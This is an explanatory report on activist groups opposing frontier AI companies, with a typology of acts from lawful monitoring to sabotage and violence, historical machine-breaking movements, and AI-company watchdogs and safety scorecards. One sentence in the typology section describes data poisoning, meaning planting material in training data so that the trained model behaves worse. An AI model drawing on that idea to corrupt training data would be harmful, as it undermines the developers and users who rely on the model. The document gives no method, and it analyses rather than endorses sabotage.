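# Groups that monitor, obstruct or sabotage frontier AI development outside official channels

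## Who these groups are and what they want

By the organisers' count in Common Dreams (2026), police arrested 13 students on 10 August 2026 after they had occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington lobbying office for two hours. Four days later Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail term for an earlier blockade of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, IBTimes UK reported in *Regain Your Humanity*.

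Both protests belong to an opposition that has formed since 2023 against the companies developing frontier AI. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the projects that build them. These systems can write, program, translate and hold a conversation, whereas older software did only one of these jobs. Training one takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most opponents of these companies stay within the law. Some block doors and go to jail for it, some have damaged property, and a few are accused of attacking people. None of them acts with authority from a state or an employer.

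The companies say openly that they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person in all areas. Their opponents fear that this could lead to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Stop AI, the group to which Kaufmyn belongs, makes the argument most bluntly in its written proposal. It argues that once an AI system does AI research better than the best human experts, it can redesign itself, and each version can build a stronger one. No experiment can show in advance that the result will never pursue a goal that leads to human extinction. The group concludes that nobody should build such a system, even if it could help with cancer or climate change. The argument rests mostly on the demand for proof of safety in advance. Hardly any technology comes with proof that it will stay safe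 forever, and demanding it makes sense only if a single failure would be irreversible.

Many people outside the activist groups share their worry. More than 1,000 researchers at frontier laboratories signed a letter warning that AI capabilities could outpace human understanding and control, according to IBTimes UK. In a US poll released with the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's polling deserves some caution because it campaigns for a ban and is the largest single funder of the protest group PauseAI, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

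### The main groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. On its site, PauseAI proposes a temporary pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (OpenAI's model of March 2023), a ban on training on copyrighted material, and liability for the companies that make the models. Its code of conduct requires protesters to be nonviolent and obey all applicable laws. PauseAI is a small organisation. It reports a presence in more than 15 countries, $600,000 in resources since 2023, and 300 people at its London march, which it calls the largest AI safety protest to date.

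Stop AI grew out of a dispute over the rule on obeying the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted to break the law in protest. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out". They launched Stop AI in 2024, and the group says it removed both men in 2025. Its social media profile calls for a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence. Its longer proposal, in a copy from September 2025, calls on governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4 and disband the companies devoted to making them. It would first outlaw any neural network trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, roughly what GPT-4 took, and later lower the limit to 10^12. The proposal compares the lower limit to the power of IBM's Watson, a quiz-playing computer from 2011, but that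 confuses a total number of operations with a speed. Watson ran at 80 trillion operations *per second*, and an ordinary laptop performs 10^12 operations in seconds. Read literally, the limit would ban nearly all machine learning, including the specialised tools that the proposal is meant to spare.

QuitGPT is a boycott campaign that urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. In *Raving Against the Machine*, its organisers told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely, that they are "not an anti-AI movement". Their terms are that OpenAI's executives stop all donations to Donald Trump and to Big Tech's super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums), and that the company refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

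Extinction Rebellion is a climate movement. The *Community weekend* page on its Dutch branch's site promises "disruptive and non-violent actions" over the climate and nature crisis. The movement's founding demands are that governments tell the truth about the emergency, cut emissions fast and let a citizens' assembly guide policy. None of these demands mentions AI, but the movement is relevant here because it opposes data centres and because UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) traces Stop AI's approach to it and to Just Stop Oil, a British climate group known for roadblocks.

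Other organisations have similar aims but do not hold demonstrations. ControlAI, for example, persuades British parliamentarians to sign statements on extinction risk, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

### Five kinds of act

The acts in question differ far more than the label "anti-AI activism" suggests. They fall into five kinds, here in rising order of severity.

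| Kind of act | Publicity | Consent of the target | Damage | Danger to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful monitoring | Results are public | Not needed | None | None |
| Civil disobedience | Public, often announced | Openly overridden | Little; work stops for hours | Low |
| Infiltration | Secret | Obtained by deceit | Lost secrets, or worse if the infiltrator means harm | Low |
| Sabotage | Usually secret | None | Intended | Possible |
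| Violence against persons | Either | None | Incidental | Intended or accepted |

Watchdogs are private groups that lawfully monitor companies and publish evidence of what they do. They have no legal powers of inspection and rely on public records and what insiders choose to tell them. Boycotts and permitted marches are also lawful, though companies may dislike them.

Civil disobedience is public, nonviolent, deliberate lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy, usually with acceptance of arrest. In autumn 2024, for example, a Stop AI organiser used *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) to announce the day, hour and gate of a coming sit-in at OpenAI. The protesters act without their target's consent. At the blockade for which Kaufmyn went to jail, police offered the group the public pavement a short distance away, but the group stayed at the door.

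Such a blockade can also be direct action, which means acting on a target oneself, for example by obstructing or damaging it, instead of asking an authority to act. The two ideas only partly overlap, since a sit-in at a ministry only appeals to the authorities and a secret break-in that disables a machine appeals to nobody. Stop AI's proposal describes its barricades in both ways. In one passage they are publicity, meant to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, a share the group takes from research on how civil resistance topples governments. Another passage claims that a small group that "repeatedly barricaded entrances" could very easily stop AGI by itself. The organiser who announced the 2024 sit-in hoped, more modestly, to be a thorn in OpenAI's side until many other communities joined in. The organiser's account is more believable, because the computers that train a model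 run in data centres far from the office.

Infiltration means entering an organisation under false pretences, or covertly using a post inside it, to gather information or cause harm. It may do less visible harm than a blockade, and an infiltrator who only copies documents might only breach a contract. It ranks higher because it works only while it stays secret, so the infiltrator can't openly answer for it in court as a blockader can.

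Sabotage is deliberate damage to property, data or operations to slow or stop a project. A blockade also interrupts operations, but once police clear it, the building works as before. Sabotage also includes data poisoning, which means placing material where AI developers will collect it for training so that the trained model behaves worse.

The last distinction is whether an act endangers life, and one set of allegations from April 2026 includes acts on both sides of it. Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and to break the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair. Breaking the doors, taken alone, would be property damage, but firebombing a house is violence against people because they may be asleep inside.

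### Where the word "vigilante" fits

Vigilantism, in the ordinary sense, is the use or threat of force by private persons, without legal authority, to prevent or punish what they regard as wrongdoing. The most widely cited scholarly definition comes from the criminologist Les Johnston. Johnston (1996), in *What Is Vigilantism?*, names six necessary features:

1. The participants plan the act in advance.
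2. They are private citizens who take part voluntarily.
3. Their activity is a form of "autonomous citizenship" and constitutes a social movement.
4. They use or threaten force.
5. They respond to an actual, potential or imputed breach of institutionalised norms.
6. They aim to control crime or other social infractions by offering security to themselves and others.

Illegality does not appear on the list, and neither does punishment. An act that lacks any one of the six falls outside the definition.

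Lawful monitoring does not meet the test because it involves no force. Civil disobedience does not meet it either, though padlocking a door comes close because it physically keeps people from passing. However, the blockaders threatened nobody and sat in front of the door until the police came. Infiltration relies on deceit and meets the test only when it is used to prepare for force.

Only some sabotage involves force. Breaking a door is force against property, and the six features don't limit force to persons. Neither does the one-sentence definition to which Johnston later shortened them in *Vigilantism*. Poisoning data involves no force in the normal sense, even if it costs a company more than a new door would. MacDonald (2026), in *Vigilantism and the Rule of Law*, questions this emphasis on force because economic harm can serve a vigilante's purpose equally well.

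Violence against people meets the requirement of force, but a lone attacker may not meet the third requirement, a social movement. Both PauseAI and Stop AI say that Moreno-Gama was never a member, and one man acting alone is hardly a movement. MacDonald suggests that requiring a social movement gives too much weight to one type of vigilantism, important in the past but rare today, in which part of a frontier community joins forces to lynch a cattle thief. For clarity, MacDonald's own paper focuses on covert violence by individuals or small groups. Without the third requirement, a planned attack meant to stop an AI executive could count as vigilantism, although MacDonald sets aside political assassination and terrorism as neighbouring cases.

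Even the violent cases differ from typical vigilantism in another way. MacDonald observes that vigilantes mostly try to enforce the law of the land where officials have failed to, but training a large AI model is legal. Someone who uses force against a laboratory is enforcing either a rule they wish existed or a very general norm against endangering other people's lives. Johnston's wording, which includes "potential" and "imputed" breaches, can stretch to cover the general norm, but whether the companies are breaching it is disputed.

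The political scientist Regina Bateson defines vigilantism more loosely, as "the extralegal prevention, investigation, or punishment of offenses". MacDonald notes that this would probably include a protest outside a company's offices. Because the definition also covers a firebombing, it is of little use for telling the two apart.

### Six motives

Fear of human extinction drives PauseAI and Stop AI, and it is the reason Kaufmyn gave for going to jail. Job loss is a more common worry. Raya Gupta, a student organiser at the Washington protest, said her generation had no guarantee of work after college. In a 2026 King's College London survey, 57% of people in Britain thought AI could bring mass unemployment, according to Aaj Tak's Hindi report *ChatGPT मेकर OpenAI के दफ्तर में घुसे प्रदर्शनकारी, 13 गिरफ्तार*.

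Concern about data centres' energy and water use brings in people who may have no view on AI. Opponents of data centres in the Netherlands, where they used 4.6% of all electricity in 2024, include Extinction Rebellion and the Dutch group Geef Tegengas (DutchNews, 2026). More than 500 people have joined a campaign against a data centre that Equinix plans to build in Amsterdam. Equinix is a US firm that rents out data-centre space and trains no frontier models. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that 71% of people in the United States oppose an AI data centre in their own area.

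Artists and writers object that companies train models on their work without permission or payment. In March 2026, about 10,000 authors in Britain put their names to an otherwise blank book, according to Aaj Tak. Military use is one of QuitGPT's grievances. Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026) reports that the campaign began over a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and surged after Altman announced on 28 February 2026 that the company would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

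A general ideology against technology differs from the other five. Its best-known adherent is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose mail bombs killed three people in the United States between 1978 and 1995 and who wanted industrial society to collapse. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned in Goldman's article against confusing groups that would destroy technology by force with groups that ask for regulation or a pause. Convincing proof that superintelligence was safe would remove PauseAI's main objection, but it would not have satisfied Kaczynski. PauseAI says that many of its members love gadgets and work in AI development.

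A group's motive does not reliably predict its methods. PauseAI and Stop AI share a fear but disagree about whether to break the law. The Washington students and Kaufmyn both refused to leave OpenAI's premises, though the students were protesting about jobs, drinking water and money in politics, and Kaufmyn about extinction. Some groups have several motives. Stop AI's proposal lists mass unemployment and the theft of artists' work alongside human extinction. Motives still matter to a company facing a blockade, because meeting one group's demands may not satisfy another. QuitGPT has said that it will end its boycott once OpenAI meets its terms on donations, surveillance and weapons. OpenAI could accept all of those terms and keep training larger models, and Stop AI would still have a reason to block its doors again.

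## Earlier movements that broke machines or blocked a technology, 1811 to 2011

Like Stop AI, opponents of other technologies over the past two centuries have hoped that a few people could stop a technology by getting in its way. They smashed knitting frames, burned computers, hammered on missile parts, occupied building sites and pulled up crops, and a few of them sent bombs. Some of the technologies were cut back, at least locally and for a time. How much the activists contributed is harder to judge, because prices, voters and regulators often had the same effect.

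### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a legendary apprentice. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) explains that they worked in three trades in three regions, and that their grievances differed more than the shared name suggests.

In Nottinghamshire the machine breakers were framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated frames. Most rented the frame from a hosier, a merchant who also paid them by the piece. They objected to falling piece rates, not to the frame itself. They also objected to "cut-ups", cheap stockings that less skilled workers could cut and sew from flat cloth knitted on a wider frame. The knitters believed that a charter of Charles II outlawed such goods and even allowed the destruction of frames that made them. Early in 1811 some of them only removed a part from each frame, which stopped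 it without lasting damage. When the hosiers refused to compromise, crowds began smashing frames. They destroyed about 1,000 of the 25,000 frames in the Midlands, according to Horn (2005), *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*.

Yorkshire's Luddites were croppers, highly skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand. They opposed the new shearing frames themselves, because the machines would have destroyed their trade. In April 1812 about 150 men attacked Rawfolds Mill near Huddersfield, where soldiers fatally wounded two of them. Later that month Luddites murdered William Horsfall, a local mill-owner. In Lancashire large crowds attacked factories that used steam-powered looms, and the defenders of one factory killed five people.

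Historians disagree about whom these men represented. Richard Jones, whose research the University of Cambridge (2012) publicised, calls them "elite craftspeople" and estimates that they never numbered more than a couple of thousand in an industry of a million workers. His estimate covers only those who took part, and many more people sympathised. In April 1812 the knitters gathered more than 10,000 signatures in a few days for a petition to Parliament. Randall notes that neither of the men who died at Rawfolds was a cropper, and the dead in Lancashire included a baker and a glazier. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, points out that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, but one of Ned Ludd's proclamations threatened informers with death, which makes their silence weaker evidence of sympathy.

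The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. It also pushed the Frame Breaking Act through Parliament, which from 20 March 1812 raised the maximum penalty for breaking a stocking frame from 14 years in a penal colony to death. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that this would backfire, because his informers refused to give evidence that might get a man hanged. Judges seem never to have passed a death sentence under the Act and relied on older laws. Even so, Randall thinks that the Act and the extra troops together changed the mood in the Midlands, where the attacks died down in March 1812. By Horn's count, the courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813.

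Hobsbawm called the Nottinghamshire knitters' frame-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". They worked in small groups across many villages and had no strike funds, so employers could easily find people to work through a strike, but nobody could work on a broken frame. The method worked for a while. In March 1811 the hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and in November they moved closer to what the knitters wanted. But some employers ignored each agreement, and the attacks resumed.

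Randall accepts that the Midlands knitters mixed violence with negotiation, as workers before them had done. He argues that the approach failed in 1811–12 because trade was too depressed for a lasting deal and the authorities would not press the hosiers to make one. He also says the phrase does not fit Lancashire, where the crowds behaved more like rebels against an occupying power. The two historians disagree less than they seem to, since Hobsbawm himself distinguished attacks meant to raise wages from attacks on the new machines themselves.

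Neither of them thinks that machine-breaking stopped the mechanisation of British industry. Horn lists some short-lived gains, including higher wages, an end to cut-ups in Nottingham and a halt to shearing frames in Yorkshire in 1812. Farm labourers had more lasting success in the Captain Swing riots of 1830. They wrecked so many threshing machines that most of southern England had far fewer of them for at least a generation.

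Some of this delay might have happened anyway. New machines often took years to pay for themselves, and in 1830 some farmers put their own threshing machines outside for the rioters to destroy. Hobsbawm concludes that nobody can say how much of the success was due to the workers and how much to employers who also disliked the machines.

A local victory could also achieve very little. Cloth workers in the West Country kept out one finishing machine until after 1815, but by then the region was losing its place in the industry to Yorkshire. When crowds destroyed James Hargreaves's spinning jennies in the 1760s, he moved to Nottinghamshire and set up again. He could expect the British state to protect him. Horn argues that French manufacturers became much more reluctant to mechanise after the machine-breaking of 1789, because it came with a revolution and they could not expect the same protection.

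### CLODO, 1980 to 1983

CLODO was a French group that burned and bombed computer offices, mostly in Toulouse. Its name stood for a committee for the "liquidation or subversion" of computers and is also French slang for a tramp. Its members said they worked in data processing. In *Résister aux sociétés de contrôle, subvertir l’informatique dominante*, Tréguer (2019) places them among the politically active hackers of the period, alongside Germany's Chaos Computer Club. In a communiqué after its attack on Philips Data Systems, CLODO (1980) described itself as one group of rebels among hundreds and refused to adopt any political programme.

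CLODO explained itself at greater length in August 1983, when it interviewed itself and sent the result to a French magazine. Maxine Holz's English translation is online as *CLODO Speaks* (2010). The group objected to who used computers and what for. It argued that governments used them to keep files on people and track them by badges and cards, while employers used them to raise profits at the expense of the poor. CLODO did not want to be taken for latter-day Luddites. It thought that turning back the clock was stupid and that computers could serve better ends. It also blamed unemployment on a brutal society that would not use microprocessors to shorten everyone's working hours.

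CLODO called its attacks mainly propaganda but believed they also caused "substantial delays". It claimed, without offering evidence, that its members planted errors in their employers' programs and that these errors cost more than the fires. If the claim is true, the errors would have been much harder to detect than arson.

In the introduction, Holz counts six attacks that the group claimed, while the translator of the 1980 communiqué counts about a dozen. The targets included several computer manufacturers and the regional government's computer centre, where explosions caused 30 million francs of damage. Nobody was hurt, which Holz credits to the saboteurs' caution. Luck may also have helped. According to a local newspaper, a fire at the manufacturer Sperry could have caused casualties if display cases had not contained it.

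In 1983 police raided a radio station and arrested five people but could not credibly connect them with CLODO, and nobody has publicly identified a member since. The attacks made companies and governments more aware of how vulnerable their computers were, but did not visibly slow the spread of computing. During the same decade the French telephone administration gave millions of households a free Minitel, a terminal for looking up information and buying things over the telephone line.

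### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Other saboteurs around Toulouse were fighting a nuclear power station at Golfech, on the Garonne. Sabotage became more frequent after a broad local movement had failed to stop the project by early 1981, according to Holz's introduction to *CLODO Speaks*. The station began producing electricity in 1990.

Open mass occupations have a better record. In February 1975 local people, many of them farmers and wine growers, occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in south-west Germany. Police cleared them after two days, but about 28,000 people then retook the site, and protesters held it for most of the year. Court cases over the building permit went on for years, until the head of the state government announced in 1983 that the region would not need the plant before 1993. It was never built. The occupation probably delayed construction long enough for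 this to happen, but weak demand for electricity made it easy for politicians to give up the project.

In 1977, police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the site of the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. The occupation lasted only about a day and delayed the plant less than the state of Massachusetts did by refusing to take part in evacuation planning. The plant's main owner went bankrupt in 1988. One of the two planned reactors went into service in 1990, and the other was never finished. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, including many at sites that protesters never occupied. Slower growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island explain most of those cancellations.

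France had the same kind of protests, but its government was determined to build nuclear plants. In 1977 a police grenade killed a demonstrator, Vital Michalon, at the Creys-Malville reactor site. François Mitterrand canceled one bitterly contested plant, at Plogoff in Brittany, after winning the presidency in 1981, but France went on to get about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power.

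The Plowshares movement has opposed nuclear weapons since September 1980, when eight religious peace activists, including the brothers Daniel and Philip Berrigan, entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, hammered on two nose cones for nuclear warheads and poured blood on documents. They then waited for the police, combining sabotage with civil disobedience. The movement's name comes from the biblical prophecy that people will beat their swords into ploughshares.

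A court sentenced them to up to ten years in prison, but a judge reduced the terms to time served after a decade of appeals. Four other activists received sentences of between eight and 18 years for damaging a missile silo in Missouri in 1984. Activists have carried out about a hundred such actions in several countries.

The United States had about 24,000 nuclear warheads in 1980 and about 5,000 in 2010. Plowshares deserves little credit for that fall. The damage it did was tiny compared with the size of the arsenal, and the large cuts followed the end of the Cold War and treaties with Moscow. The wider peace movement may have helped make those treaties popular, but millions of people in that movement took no part in sabotage.

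### Genetically modified crops

On 26 July 1999 Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace in Britain, led a group of activists into a field of genetically modified (GM) maize in Norfolk and began cutting it down. The field was part of a government trial programme. Prosecutors charged 28 people with theft and criminal damage. In April 2000 a jury acquitted them of theft but could not agree on criminal damage, and in September a second jury acquitted them of that too. They admitted what they had done but relied on the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which excuses people who honestly believe they must act at once to protect other property, in this case neighbouring crops that GM pollen might have reached. The argument resembles the necessity defence but rests on a statute. Jury verdicts set no precedent, so the acquittal did not make crop destruction legal.

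The activists failed to wreck the whole programme, so it still produced results. These were published in 2003 and showed that GM beet and oilseed rape left less food for wildlife than the conventional crops did, while GM maize left more. In 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize with conditions. Its owner, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers have never grown a GM crop commercially.

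French activists were just as open and more persistent. In 1999 the farmers' leader José Bové helped destroy GM rice at a public research centre in Montpellier, for which he later went to prison. A network called the Faucheurs volontaires ("voluntary reapers") formed in 2003 and invited people to pull up trial crops in daylight. In 2008 the government banned the growing of the only GM maize then on French farms, and made destroying GM crops a specific offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the crop was part of a research trial. The reapers continued, and in 2010 they uprooted 70 experimental vines in Colmar, where public researchers were studying resistance to a plant virus. By the mid-2010s France had no open-air GM trials left.

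Of all these movements, the opponents of GM crops came closest to getting what they wanted, but commercial growing would probably have stalled even if they had destroyed no crops. British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own products before the Norfolk action, and the European Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004.

Crop destruction had a clearer effect on research, because it made trials expensive. When Rothamsted Research tested a GM wheat in England in 2012 and 2013, it spent about £730,000 on the science and more than £2 million on fences and other security. GM crops still spread outside Europe, and by 2011 farmers worldwide were growing them on about 160 million hectares, mostly in the Americas.

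### Animal laboratories

Infiltration helped campaigners against animal experiments win their greatest legislative success. In 1981 Alex Pacheco, a co-founder of the group PETA, volunteered at a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, and secretly photographed monkeys living in filthy cages with untreated wounds. Police raided the laboratory, and a court convicted its lead researcher of cruelty. An appeals court overturned the conviction, but the scandal helped persuade Congress to tighten the rules for laboratory animals in 1985.

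The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS), a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms, also began with infiltration. In 1997 Channel 4 broadcast footage of staff hitting and shaking beagles, filmed by Zoe Broughton, who had taken a job there. Two employees admitted cruelty. In 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), which set out to close the company.

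SHAC and its sympathisers demonstrated outside the homes of HLS's staff, suppliers and investors, and some of them sent threats, made false accusations of child abuse and set fire to cars. In 2001 masked attackers beat the company's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his house. The campaign fits the ordinary definition of vigilantism much better than anything Plowshares did, because the campaigners used fear to punish people for legal work. It also nearly succeeded. Banks and insurers abandoned HLS, and the British government had to arrange insurance for the company and let it use an account at the Bank of England.

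In 2005 Parliament made it a crime to threaten a company's business partners, or commit certain unlawful acts against them, in order to harm animal research. In 2006 the US Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which covers threats against people connected with such businesses. A New Jersey court had already convicted six American campaigners, who received one to six years in prison. In 2009 an English judge sentenced seven leading members of SHAC to four to 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail. Police had also placed undercover officers in British animal rights groups. SHAC closed in 2014, and HLS continued under another name after a merger.

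Animal experiments in Britain rose from about 2.7 million procedures in 2000 to 3.8 million in 2011, largely because scientists were breeding more genetically altered mice. Campaigns against animal research did stop some projects. The University of Cambridge gave up its plan for a primate laboratory in 2004, partly because of the cost of security. Oxford lost its building contractor under similar pressure but finished its laboratory.

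### Kaczynski and the 2011 attack in Mexico

Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a former mathematics professor who lived in a cabin in Montana. Over 17 years he planted or posted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. His victims included academics, computer shop owners and a geneticist. His last bomb killed Gilbert Murray, the head of a timber industry group, who opened a parcel addressed to his predecessor.

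In 1995 Kaczynski promised to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his essay against technology. The *Washington Post* published it that September, and his brother, who recognised the ideas and style, went to the FBI. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023. His violence brought him readers, some of whom admire the essay and condemn the murders. It had no measurable effect on technology, and the personal computer and the internet reached the public during his campaign.

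On 8 August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. One of them, Alejandro Aceves, worked in robotics. A Mexican group called Individualidades tendiendo a lo salvaje, roughly "individuals tending towards the wild", claimed the attack. It praised Kaczynski and warned that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, could end in self-copying machines that consumed all life. The bombers made no demands of their victims, whereas the Luddites had usually told employers what to change. Research in robotics and nanotechnology continued in Mexico and elsewhere.

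### What frontier AI shares with these targets

A frontier AI project needs a very large data centre, and few of these exist. In this respect it looks more like a nuclear power programme than like thousands of knitting frames in village workshops. Data centres, like reactors, are slow and expensive to build and need permits that local opponents can challenge. Unlike a reactor, however, a training run can be moved to another site. Developers also save copies of the model during training, so an interrupted run can usually resume from the last copy, whereas activists who pull up a GM crop trial destroy a season's data.

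AI also has many rival builders, as did textiles, computing and GM seeds. If protesters closed OpenAI, its customers could go to Anthropic or Google, much as HLS's clients could have taken their tests to another laboratory. Knowledge of how to build AI also spreads easily, because researchers change employers, publish their methods and release models that anyone can download. AI's opponents therefore face the same problem that the Lancashire crowds had with Hargreaves. The spread of knowledge is also one reason Kaczynski's approach was hopeless even on its own terms, since he was attacking individuals for knowledge that thousands of others had. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because their designs are secret and the material is scarce, so few states can build them.

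Governments have a large interest in AI, as OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon suggests. They had a similar interest in nuclear weapons and in the military and administrative computers that CLODO attacked. Strong state interest has usually worked against activists. The British government sent an army against the Luddites and, in effect, became HLS's banker. GM crops mattered much less to European governments, and shoppers could easily refuse them. AI's opponents can ask customers to cancel their subscriptions, as QuitGPT does, but they cannot expect governments to be indifferent.

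| Case | Secrecy | Target | Harm to persons | Public support | Legal response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Disguised, at night; some open crowds | Knitting frames, shearing frames, power looms | At least one murder; troops and defenders killed more | Wide in their own districts | Troops, death penalty, hangings | Brief wage gains and local delays; mechanisation continued |
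| CLODO, 1980–83 | Anonymous | Computer firms and government computer centres | None | Little sign of any | Police never identified a member | More attention to security; computing spread |
| Plowshares, from 1980 | Secret entry, then open surrender | Warhead parts, missile silos | None | Small religious and pacifist base | Prison, in a few cases for many years | Publicity; treaties and the end of the Cold War cut arsenals |
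| Nuclear site occupations, 1970s | Open | Reactor building sites | Police killed a protester in France | Strong locally at Wyhl | Mass arrests, evictions | Wyhl abandoned; elsewhere cost and demand decided more |
| GM crop destruction, from 1999 | Mostly open | Field trials | None | Wide distrust of GM food | Acquittal in 2000; new French offence in 2008 | Trials became costly or ceased; retailers and regulators had already blocked sales |
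| Campaign against HLS, 1999–2014 | Open protests, secret attacks | Staff, suppliers, banks, insurers | Beatings, threats, arson | Some for animal welfare, little for the violence | New laws in Britain and the US; up to 11 years in prison | HLS survived; animal experiments increased |
| Kaczynski, 1978–95 | Secret | Academics, businesspeople | 3 dead, 23 injured | Very little | Life in prison | No effect on technology |
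| Mexican parcel bomb, 2011 | Secret | Two professors | 2 injured | Very little | Criminal investigation | Research continued |

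## Watching AI companies from outside and from inside, 2023 to 2026

The watchdogs that follow AI companies work mostly from documents the companies publish, whereas campaigners against animal experiments got some of their best evidence by taking jobs in laboratories. AI companies have published plenty of these documents since 2023. Most large developers now have a safety framework, which sets out what the company will do if a model becomes capable of serious harm. They have also made pledges to governments, and with most new models they publish a "system card", a report on how they tested the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris the following February. Almost all of these promises were voluntary, so no official had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

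### How a watchdog works

Companies can rewrite their web pages at any time, so a watchdog starts by saving dated copies. Software compares each new version with the last and flags every added or deleted word. Most changes are trivial, and a person has to pick out the few that alter a promise.

The Midas Project, a small US nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, monitors AI companies' policies. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed its 2023 safety commitments to the Biden administration from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section to its site showing how it was meeting them. The Midas Project was right about the deletion, but deleting commitments from a website doesn't prove that a company has changed its practices.

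The next step is to compare promises with actions, which sometimes only requires checking whether a company met a deadline. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and said a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the framework in August.

Other comparisons take expertise. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the site AI Lab Watch, read the test results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published with their models up to mid-2025. He concluded that the companies mostly failed to explain why the results meant the models were safe. A company can dispute such a finding much more easily than a missed deadline.

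Watchdogs then publish their findings and try to interest journalists. In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies, released a long dossier called the "OpenAI Files". It covered OpenAI's restructuring, Altman's honesty, the company's record on safety and transparency, and its leaders' conflicts of interest. For example, it contrasted OpenAI's early promise to cap investors' profits at 100 times their investment with its later plan to remove the cap.

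Most of the material in the OpenAI Files had already appeared in news reports, court papers and statements by former employees. The collection was useful mainly for putting this scattered evidence in one place, where readers could trace each claim to its source. The two groups stated that they had received no money or help from Elon Musk or any of OpenAI's competitors. This mattered because Musk owns xAI and was suing OpenAI over the same restructuring. OpenAI said publicly that its nonprofit parent would stay in control. The company later subpoenaed the Midas Project in the Musk lawsuit.

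### The scorecards

Some watchdogs grade the companies. Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 and ran it alone. He listed what he thought a responsible company would do, in categories such as risk assessment, preventing misuse, security and sharing information, and weighted each category. Anthropic came first, with well under half of the available points. The weights were his own judgment, but he published them, so readers who disagreed could recalculate the scores.

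The Future of Life Institute has a larger operation. Its AI Safety Index, first published in December 2024, collects evidence on each company from public documents and from a questionnaire that the company may fill in. A panel of outside experts then grades the companies in six areas:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival
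- governance and accountability
- information sharing

In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D-. No company scored above a D for existential safety.

A year earlier Anthropic had received a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, and Meta an F. Improvements in these grades don't necessarily mean that the companies became safer, because the institute also cut its indicators from 42 to 35. A company can also raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does, which may be good but is different from reducing the danger. Google DeepMind complained in July 2025 that the index left out much of its safety work. This is a fair objection to any score built on public documents, although companies can fill the gaps by answering the questionnaire.

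Most of the institute's money comes from a gift of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made in 2021. Musk gave it $10 million in its early years, though this doesn't seem to have raised xAI's grades. The larger problem is that the institute wants nobody to build superintelligence, yet in the existential safety section it asks companies how they would control it. A panel of experts gives the grades, but the institute picks the experts and writes the questions.

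AI Lab Watch and the index both ranked Anthropic first. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both relied on largely the same documents and reflected similar ideas about what a safe company would do.

### A claim under SB 53

In January 2026 a California law, SB 53, made some of the voluntary promises enforceable. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to mislead the public about whether they do. Companies may write their own frameworks and change them later. The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

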